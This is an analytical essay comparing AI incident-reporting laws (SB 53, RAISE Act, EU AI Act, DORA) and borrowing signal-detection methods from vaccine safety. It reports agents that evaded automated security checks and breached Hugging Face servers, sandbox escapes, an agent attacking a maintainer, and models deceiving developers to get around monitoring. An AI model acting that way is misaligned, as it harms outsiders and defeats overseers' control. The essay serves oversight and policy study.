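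| AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" with a high-risk system | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU has postponed its main high-risk rules until at least December 2027 |
| Code of Practice | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | EU AI Office | As above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, but Article 55 has applied since August 2025 |
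| DORA | A "major" computer incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it | In force since January 2025 |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition covers theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, a term with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind of incident requires no harm: a model deceives its developer to get around controls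 or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the New York law tied safety incidents to a critical harm threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage.

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a conclusion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the 72-hour rule a marked departure from California's.

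The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers even a single death or case of serious harm to health, as well as serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

DORA replaces most of these adjectives with numbers. Under the European Commission's 2024 rules for classifying incidents, a failure that affects a critical service is major if it passes at least two thresholds. These include more than 100,000 clients affected, or more than 10% of the clients who use the service; more than two hours of downtime; effects in at least two member states; and costs above €100,000. A successful malicious break-in to such a service is major even if it passes no other threshold.

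Financial firms must also report two or more incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the thresholds. Suppose a bank with two million clients has two one-hour outages from the same faulty update, each of which affects 60,000 different clients and costs €60,000. Neither outage is reportable alone, but together they pass the thresholds for clients and costs. Under SB 53, by contrast, catastrophic harm has to arise "from a single incident".

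### An eight-step test for escalation

A report to one government doesn't settle whether other countries need to act. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to decide that in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a fuller version of their stress-testing paper. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and older industries. They kept those that bore on the decision, had a precedent and could work with the information available at the time. They left out the intentions of whoever caused the incident, for example, because investigators rarely know them early on. The eight remaining criteria form a sequence of questions:

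1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Does it belong to a field that the rules exclude, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation, such as expert help with a biological weapon, theft of model weights or loss of control by the developer?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents that should count together?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
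6. Is it spreading across borders, so that countries need to contain it together?
7. Could it leave irreversible harm outside the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other developers or countries share?

The team escalates each incident, issues an alert or discards it. Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert only shares information or offers support. The process ends if the answer to the first question is "no", and the team escalates the case if the answer to the third is "yes", even before anyone has confirmed harm.

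The team escalated the Grok deepfakes case because of its answer to the fourth question. Thousands of people used the image generator in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 an hour. A single fake picture can do great harm to the person in it, but no government would convene others over one picture. The users had not coordinated, so there was no single campaign to report either. But the same feature of the same model made all the pictures, so under the framework the team assessed them together.

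The paper is inconsistent about the next step. A case must reach Level 4 to escalate on severity, but Gomez and colleagues found that the deepfakes did not reach that level in any single category of harm. Another assessor using the same scale could have answered "no" here and relied on the later question about spread across borders.

OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge user to the police failed the first question because the team treated ChatGPT as a channel through which someone might have detected the danger, not as a cause of the shooting. That boundary is sensible, since otherwise every phone company whose customer planned a crime would have an incident to report. But ChatGPT's role in the shooting is disputed. The families' lawsuits accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, and evidence that the chatbot had encouraged the user would change the answer to the first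 question. The boundary also excludes a company's failure to act on its own alert, however serious, from the framework's definition of an AI incident.

| Incident | Result | Main facts |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Escalate | State-linked group used Claude Code against targets in several countries |
| Grok deepfakes | Escalate | Many small harms from one feature |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Hospital admissions and deaths across several providers, with no single starting event |
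| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked operations used AI to produce fake news articles and media |
| Russian "Pravda" network of more than 280 websites | Escalate | Seeded AI training data; ten chatbots repeated its claims at a rate of 33% in one audit |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens |
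| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | He had rejected its code; operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| Tumbler Ridge police referral | Discard | AI not in the chain of causes |

On the published facts, none of the five escalated cases clearly meets the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. The chatbot cases include deaths, but no loss of control and no single catastrophe. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the human operators deceived Claude, whereas SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer. A state official who relied on mandatory reports might therefore not have heard about any of the five. The drafters aimed at catastrophes, so this doesn't mean the law failed at its purpose.

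The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the framework's questions. The framework is meant to prompt early action on help with chemical and biological weapons, but the question about AI's role comes first. If the police have not yet examined a suspect's chatbot history, a credible plot could end in "discard" before anyone reaches the rule for immediate escalation. The accused in India already knew some toxicology, which made AI help less likely, so discarding this case may well be right. In future cases, an answer of "not yet known" on AI's role should lead to an alert and a request for the chat records.

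### Four ways a rule can miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues compared the eight criteria with the EU and California rules and found four weaknesses.

A trigger that requires confirmed harm can fire too late, most clearly when model weights are stolen. The developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next. In California the theft becomes reportable only when it results in death or injury, which may happen months later in another country, where investigators may never trace the harm back to the model. The paper says SB 53 also counts property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower chapter, where it only helps define which employees get protection, so the reporting duty is narrower than the paper suggests. The Code of Practice handles weight theft better because it treats it as a cybersecurity breach that developers must report within five days.

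Rules that apply to each incident separately miss harm that builds up across incidents. DORA therefore groups incidents by root cause. Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents that share a technical cause, such as one model or dataset; that involve the same behaviour in different models; or that share a context, such as the same adversary.

No developer can see its competitors' incidents, so only a body that receives reports from all of them could find most of these patterns. Even those reports would not have revealed the campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, because it left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found it.

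Some legal tests are too vague to apply quickly. The EU's definition includes an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer with a deadline cannot measure. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins in advance and testing them on real incidents in tabletop exercises. For deepfakes, a stand-in might be the number of sexualised images of identifiable people that a service produces in a day. That number is quick to check but easier to game, for instance by counting only the images that victims report.

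The fourth weakness is that rules written for events are applied to standing conditions, which are continuing harms with no clear start or end. The study's main example is the psychological harm linked to chatbots. A deadline of "within 15 days of discovering the incident" has no clear meaning when the harm is ongoing.

### Tolerances for harm that doesn't stop

Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance for standing conditions and reporting departures from it. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm. Developers would then measure these harms continuously, whereas today's disclosures are occasional research snapshots. No one could set the tolerances until this was done. Three kinds of change would be reportable: a spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period, and the crossing of a limit for a particular kind of harm.

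Each kind of rule catches something the others can miss. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for a mental-health crisis. If the company had to report any rise of more than 10% from one week to the next, a jump to 560,000 would trigger a report. A rise of 2% a week never would, although the weekly total would reach 1.4 million after a year. A rule on sustained increases would catch that rise if its window were long enough.

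Neither rule tests whether the starting level is acceptable. If the first 500,000 cases become the baseline, a product that was already harmful when measurement began can stay that way without a report, while a safer competitor may have to report a much smaller number because it is a rise. A fixed limit is therefore also needed, even if it is hard to agree on. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the project, lists defining acceptable baselines among the next steps.

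The company also runs the classifier that produces the count. It can lower the count without making anyone safer by narrowing its definition of a risk factor. Better detection would raise the count, so the company might have to report a crisis that is no worse than before, which would discourage it from improving the classifier. Both problems shrink if the company has to run the old and new classifiers side by side for several weeks and publish both counts.

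A reliable baseline requires a lot of data. Too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to show trends, and most of the conversations that could supply the data belong to private companies. Gomez and colleagues expect that developers would have to pool their figures. Without shared rules, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

### The limits of ten cases

The ten results don't measure the framework's accuracy, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare them with. The team made the judgments itself and acknowledges that other assessors might disagree with some of them. It recommends exercises in which people from several kinds of organisation classify the same incidents. Even if such a group agreed with all ten results, the sample is so small that this would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about one in four.

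The team also changed details of each case, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data were available, to find where the result would switch. This is a good way to locate a boundary, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary incidents fall on the wrong side of it.

The study doesn't measure false alarms. It looks for serious incidents that rules would miss, and all its proposals would lead to more escalation. To find out how many false alarms they would cause, someone would have to run the framework on incidents that weren't chosen for being interesting. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists one of the ten cases as incident 1375. If the framework escalated 5% of 1,375 incidents, it would trigger about 69 international mobilisations, and officials would soon treat them as routine.

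Any severity scale also favours harms that are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues concede that deaths and property damage fit thresholds better than lost dignity or political manipulation, and that ranking them all on one scale involves a value judgment. They suggest raising severity levels when the victims are children or people with an existing psychosis. Companies already try to identify such users with age prediction and mental-health indicators, but no severity scale yet takes account of them.

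### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No physical injuries are known, and the known damage seems far below $1 billion. The breach could therefore be a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring.

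There is a reasonable case that the agents deceived their own developer. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans. OpenAI could reply that all this happened during the ExploitGym test, and SB 53 exempts behavior during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". But ExploitGym's designers wanted to see whether agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive their developer. The exemption would also be hard to apply to what agents did in May, during training.

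OpenAI could more plausibly dispute whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe, and these agents carried one out. Someone who thinks the agents could have done the same to a hospital network or a power company would say the risk was demonstrated, while someone who looks at what they took from Hugging Face would probably disagree. The law's text supports either reading, and OpenAI would choose first.

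If the breach was reportable, the deadline would depend on what starts the clock. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so California's deadline would have been 4 August. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 23 July. A regulator might argue that OpenAI already knew enough on 27 June, when responders traced the port sweep to its agents. New York's deadline would then have been 30 June, eleven days before the break-in started, and California's would have been 12 July, the day after it started.

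Both American laws can cover a model that its developer never released. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. California might therefore have learned of the breach from such a summary even if OpenAI decided that it was not a critical safety incident.

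The EU's duties probably don't cover the main model involved. As The Next Web points out, Article 55 duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that an internal research model did most of the damage. The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption makes sense for harmless experiments, but it rests on the assumption that an unreleased model can't affect outsiders, which proved false in July.

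GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, which gives another possible basis for requiring a report. If OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU, it could hardly rely on the exemption for all of the agents' conduct. A regulator would still have to establish that the breach did serious harm to property or met another part of the definition. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cyberattack involving the model would be enough to require a report, due five days after the company became aware of the model's involvement.

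The public may not learn how OpenAI classified the breach. Incident reports to California and New York are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised totals, California each year from 2027 and New York from 2028. State attorneys general have used their general powers to respond. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. Officials can obtain more with a subpoena than a company would put in a short incident report, but only after they have heard of the incident from someone else. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, including what the engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then use the traces to check the classification.

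### How a company can avoid a report

Gomez and colleagues call the central weakness of these laws "detection asymmetry." In most AI incidents, the developer holds almost all the early evidence and has the least incentive to report it. People who could assess the harm don't know that anything has happened.

The simplest way to avoid reporting an incident is not to discover it. Both states' deadlines depend on what the developer has found out, so a developer has an incentive not to review its old logs. The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also don't require a developer to keep records of events it decided not to report, so it can delete the evidence under an ordinary data-retention policy and leave a regulator little to review.

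A company that prefers not to report deception by a model can dispute how the incident is classified. It can question whether the behaviour was really deceptive, whether it subverted a control, whether the test was designed to elicit it and whether the added risk was material. None of these arguments requires a lie, and small biases add up when an incident must meet all four conditions to be reportable. Suppose a neutral reviewer would find each condition met in 80% of doubtful cases, and a reviewer with a stake in the answer in 60%. If the four judgments are independent, the neutral reviewer would report 41% of the cases and the reviewer with a stake 13%.

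The company can also choose how to count incidents. Whether a recurring failure is one incident or many is an unsolved problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A series of sandbox escapes may not reach any reporting threshold if the company counts it as ten small incidents. DORA addresses this by counting incidents with a common root cause together, but the firm still makes the first judgment about whether the causes are the same.

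A company might not "discover" an incident until it finishes investigating. Engineers may be sure on Monday that an agent left its sandbox, while the lawyers take three weeks to decide whether this was a loss of control. The countdown to California's reporting deadline arguably doesn't start until they decide. New York's reasonable belief standard is clearly better, because a regulator can use emails and logs to work out when the company had the facts.

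Gomez and colleagues considered whether their analysis might help companies exploit the gaps. They judged the risk low because the gaps are in public texts, which company lawyers can read for themselves.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and audits

Developers still have good reasons to report. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that hid an incident would have to be careful about any later statement on the subject.

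The fines by themselves are too small to change much. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in legal fees and lost sales, concealing it would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out and fine the company. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue on providers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million, and even a 1% chance of paying the full amount has an expected cost of $6 million, more than the cost of reporting. Both American laws also require all frontier developers to report but penalize only the large ones for not reporting, so a start-up with a powerful model and few customers faces no fine.

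The risk of exposure is probably the stronger deterrent. The victim of a breach may discover it independently, as Hugging Face did, and California and New York both accept incident reports from the public. Once exposed, an unreported incident becomes evidence in lawsuits and press coverage. The risk of exposure protects outsiders least when they have the least information, for example when an agent leaves its sandbox and does no visible damage. Those are also the incidents that would give a regulator the earliest warning.

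SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the reporting law, and they don't have to show that anyone was in danger. An engineer in such a job can therefore report an incident they think the company has misclassified. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

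This protection is valuable but covers few people. A researcher who sees a strange log while working on something else may not count as a "covered employee", although California's general whistleblower law can still apply. Employees can report only what they know about. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, different teams at OpenAI saw different warnings, and perhaps nobody saw enough of them to suspect a reportable incident.

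An auditor could look at all the teams' records. California State Assembly documents describe an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final text only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to outside verification.

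The rest of the Illinois law resembles its predecessors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in the most urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also strengthens internal reporting for whistleblowers.

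The audits start on 1 January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that large developers must undergo one every year and publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The state can ask for the full report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract.

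The audits could miss under-classified incidents, because the law directs auditors to model risks and mitigations, which they could cover without opening a single incident file. Suppose a developer recorded 400 internal incidents in a year and wrongly classified four as not reportable. An auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking the 50 most serious unreported incidents would work much better, provided the developer had not also understated the severity of those four. The auditor would therefore need the original alerts and logs as well as the company's own list of incidents. Even then, an annual audit could find a misclassified incident a year after it happened. That would help correct the company's later reports but would be too late to warn the organisation that the company's agents had attacked.

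## Vaccine and drug safety: alerts from counts of reports

Under the AI reporting laws, regulators mostly wait for the developer to decide that something serious has happened. Drug regulators also hear from patients and doctors, who can report without proving anything. Two US federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals.

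A single report seldom shows that a product did harm. If a million people are vaccinated in a month, some will have a stroke or a seizure the following week that the vaccine didn't cause, and nothing in one patient's report shows whether the vaccine caused that patient's illness. Regulators therefore look across many reports for an illness that occurs more often than coincidence would explain. They call this kind of alert a signal, and it starts an investigation.

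### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug, but they can compare its reports with those for other drugs. The table gives an invented example.

| Reports about | Liver failure | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,500 | d = 198,500 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of the drug's own reports by its share of all other reports:

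PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)].

Liver failure makes up 3% of the new drug's reports and 0.75% of the others, so the PRR is 4. A common rule raises an alert when there are at least 3 reports, the PRR is at least 2 and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the number of reports is from the number expected if the drug made no difference. Here about 3 reports would be expected and there are 12, so chi-squared is about 27 and the rule raises an alert.

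The rule's minimum count prevents an alert based on one or two patients, the ratio excludes small differences, and chi-squared excludes many differences that chance could produce. But chi-squared still reaches 4 by chance in about one test in 20. In half of those tests the reaction is unusually common rather than unusually rare, so a regulator who checked 10,000 drug-reaction pairs could get up to about 230 false alarms. That is tolerable if an alert only leads someone to read the case files.

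The PRR compares shares of reports, and the table includes nobody who took the drug and stayed well. A PRR of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely.

### Adding up small increases

The PRR is a snapshot. To watch a count over time, a regulator can use a cumulative sum, which carries small excesses over from one week to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k).

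Here x_t is the number of reports in week t, and k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The running total S starts at zero, can't fall below it, and raises an alert when it exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the baseline is 20 reports a week, k is 5 and h is 15.

| Week | Reports | Reports minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 31 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 33 | 8 | 16 (alert) |

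A simpler rule would raise an alert when any one week is three standard deviations above the baseline. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, which puts the threshold at 33.4. This rule has not raised an alert by week 4, because that week's 33 reports are just below the threshold and the rule does not take into account the rise over the three weeks before.

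The allowance k also sets how large an increase must be to count toward an alert. A steady 24 reports a week, 20% above the baseline, would never raise an alert. Lowering k would catch this increase but would also cause more false alarms. The proposed tolerances for continuing AI harms would need a similar rule, and someone would have to choose the same three numbers.

### Why weekly checks need a higher threshold

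A regulator that keeps testing for harm will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. If it tests each week's new reports separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. If it instead tests all the data collected so far, the chance grows more slowly, because each test mostly reuses the data from the last one. It still rises from 5% with one test to about 19% with ten and about 32% with fifty.

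The maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT) corrects for this. In its simplest form, the analyst works out how many cases, E, to expect among the vaccinated at the ordinary rate of the illness. If the observed number c is higher than E, the test calculates

c × ln(c/E) − (c − E).

The maxSPRT score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the increase in risk that best fits the data and no increase. The analyst sets one threshold for the whole monitoring period, high enough that a harmless vaccine has only a 5% chance of ever crossing it. If monitoring is to last until 10 cases would be expected with a harmless vaccine, the threshold is about 3.5. Suppose that 4 cases are expected so far. A single test with the same 5% limit would raise an alert at 9 cases. With maxSPRT, 10 cases score only 3.2, so an alert takes 11 cases, which score 4.1. maxSPRT requires the two extra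 cases so that the analyst can check the data every week without exceeding the 5% limit.

Other versions divide the permitted error among the tests. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that each test uses a share of that error in proportion to how much of the planned information has arrived. Because early samples are small, analysts can do little to adjust for other differences between patients, so the paper recommends following an alert with a large cohort study.

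The Vaccine Safety Datalink, the American system that pioneered these methods, uses health plans' electronic records, so it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Unlike VAERS, it also includes data on people who were vaccinated and stayed well. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* dates the network to 1990 and its use of rapid repeated testing to 2005.

Repeated testing has done well on drugs whose risks were already known. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of maxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known risks of four of five drugs and raised no alert for two allergy medicines included as harmless comparisons. Five drugs are too few to estimate sensitivity, but the test also checked for false alerts, which many tests of monitors don't do.

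The correction for repeated looks also assumes that old data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". Health records often break it, because a hospital may add a late diagnosis or correct a date after the analyst has run that week's test.

### RotaShield: an alert that was right

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it.

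The 15 reports could signal a real excess of cases, even though they were no more than chance would predict. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and at the ordinary rate of about 51 cases a year per 100,000 infants, some 15 would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. Twelve of the reported infants had fallen ill that quickly. Because doctors report only some of the cases they see to a voluntary system, the actual number could have been well above 15. It was also suspicious that 13 of the 15 reported cases followed the first of the three doses.

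Early data from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. On 16 July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine while it investigated. Its researchers compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, across 19 states. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high in the 3 to 14 days after a first dose. In October the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine and a CDC advisory committee stopped recommending it.

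The pause came a little over ten months after licensing, and the withdrawal three months later. The final estimate was roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. The CDC could reasonably pause on weak evidence because few American children died of rotavirus. In countries where it killed many, the same 15 reports might have justified continuing vaccination during the investigation.

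### Menactra: an alert that faded

In 2005 American doctors began giving adolescents Menactra, a vaccine against meningococcal disease. By that autumn VAERS had five reports of teenagers who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, within about a month of the injection. By September 2006 there were 17 reports. Among people aged 11 to 19, the reported rate was about 1.8 times the expected rate, with a margin of error from almost no increase to a tripling.

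The health authorities published the reports and advised caution for people who had already had the syndrome, but kept recommending the vaccine to everyone else. Researchers then searched the insurance claims of 9.6 million people aged 11 to 18, of whom 1.4 million had received the vaccine. They confirmed 72 cases of the syndrome, and none of the patients had been vaccinated in the six weeks before falling ill. The CDC's advisers dropped the precaution in 2010, nearly five years after the first alert.

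Even that study could not rule out as many as five extra cases per million vaccinated people, once the researchers allowed for another 129 possible cases with missing or incomplete medical records. A false alarm of this kind can take much longer to settle than a real one, because only a very large study can show that a rare side effect is absent, but the wait did little harm here because the response had been mild.

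### How reports inflate or hide a harm

Suppose 200 people a week fall ill after taking a drug and 10% of them report it, which gives the baseline of 20 reports a week in the earlier example. A newspaper article then raises the reporting rate to 15%. Reports rise to 30 a week, and the cumulative sum crosses its threshold in the fourth week, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

A weekly count can also miss a growing harm. If 300 people a week fall ill but only one in 15 reports it, the count stays at 20 and no alert fires. Interest often fades once a side effect is familiar, so reporting can decline while the harm grows. If twice as many people take the drug, reports double to 40 a week and the rule fires in the second week, even though the risk per patient hasn't changed. The count alone can't show whether a drug has become riskier, more widely used or more talked about.

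The PRR avoids part of this problem. If people become more likely to report all reactions to all drugs, both halves of the ratio rise and the effect largely cancels out, but the effect of publicity about one drug and one reaction does not. In the liver-failure example, suppose the new drug had only 3 such reports out of 400, a PRR of 1. If a law firm looking for clients then files reports for nine more patients, the PRR rises to 3.9 and the drug passes all three tests. All nine cases may be genuine, but no law firm was filing reports for similar patients on other drugs.

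Extra reports can also hide a signal. If the new drug still has its original 12 reports of liver failure, but patients send in 1,200 reports of a mild rash, liver failure falls from 3% of the drug's reports to 0.75%. The PRR drops to 1 and the alert disappears. A manufacturer could cause this by collecting large numbers of trivial complaints. A regulator can guard against it by also tracking the raw number of serious reports.

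Removing duplicates is the most basic defence. A patient, a doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same case, so a single case can reach the rule's minimum of three reports. But to match reports, analysts need details such as dates and ages, which privacy rules may require to be removed. If they match too loosely, they can merge reports about two different patients.

A second source of data helps if its errors have a different cause. Insurance claims settled the Menactra question because a clinic bills for treating a patient whether or not the patient has read about the vaccine. Such data cover fewer people, often arrive late, and record only problems that bring someone to a doctor.

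Comparison groups can mislead as well. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink tried its methods on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier studies had led its researchers to expect fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, but the data seemed to show more. Each site's figures showed that recorded seizures had been rising over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. Children who received the newer vaccine were therefore being compared with children from years when more seizures had gone unrecorded. A new alert can have the same cause, so Korean researchers who tested COVID-19 vaccines monthly against background rates reran the analysis under other assumptions when a signal appeared, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

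### A sequential test for reports about any system

Someone harmed by an algorithm, like a patient who falls ill after a vaccination, has only their own case to judge from. A person refused a loan, for example, can't tell from one refusal whether the lender's software treats people like them unfairly. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes collecting reports of such experiences and testing, as each one arrives, whether any group files more than its size would explain.

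The method requires knowing each group's share of everyone who dealt with the system. It raises an alert when the evidence shows that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of those people. If young men are 10% of the vaccinated and β is 2, it raises an alert when the evidence shows that they account for more than 20% of reports.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. Each group starts with an imaginary dollar, which the test stakes on the next report coming from that group. At the largest stake, the 10% group's money grows by 80% when the report comes from the group and shrinks by 20% when it doesn't. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the bets break even on average. The test raises an alert when a group's money reaches $290, a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm among 29 groups to 10%. If half of all reports came from the 10%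 group, an alert would take about 31 reports at the largest stake. The actual test adjusts its stake based on earlier reports, so it may need more.

Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Young men do have a raised risk, so a correct test should flag them. With β set at 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, on dates from 22 February to 28 March. At a stricter β of 3, they flagged this group after 70 to 111 reports, the last on 20 April. The alerts for boys aged 12 to 17 came between 8 May and 6 June, around the time vaccination opened to 12-to-15-year-olds.

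Those dates come from hindsight. The replay began with reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone had already suspected the right illness. Dai and colleagues suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have prompted the search. A regulator looking for an unknown harm would have to test many illnesses at once and demand more evidence for each. Dai and colleagues also had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were men by the share who were young, because the government's figures did not combine sex and age.

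The order in which reports arrived also affected how soon a group was flagged. In 100 random reshufflings, the fastest version flagged a group by the hundredth report every time, the betting version about 80 times, and the most cautious version about 20 times. The fastest version's error guarantee holds only approximately, so its designers made it wait for at least 25 reports.

A second experiment used 183,000 refused mortgage applications from three large American lenders in 2019. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated who would complain. They wanted to detect refusals of applicants with healthy finances, and they checked 115 groups. At β = 1.2, the betting version needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to raise an alert, depending on the assumptions about who complains. At β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. One cautious version raised no alert within 40,000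 reports under the assumptions that made detection slowest.

A group can file many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily, and the test can't distinguish the two causes. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how readily any group reports. If no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as the average person, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm. The assumption failed in one scenario of the mortgage simulation, where applicants with poor finances were the most likely to complain and some groups filed up to 2.7 times as many reports per real harm as the average. The fastest test, with β at 1.6, then flagged groups whose true rate of harm was on average only 5% above normal.

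An organised campaign could exploit this by having one group's members report everything. A company could offer its complaint form only in English, so that groups who mostly use other languages hardly appear in the reports. Because the method compares groups with each other, it would also miss a fault that harms everyone equally. If a new version of a chatbot gave all its users dangerous medical advice, complaints would come from every group in proportion to its size. A cumulative sum on the total number of complaints would work better in that case.

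### What users notice before monitors do

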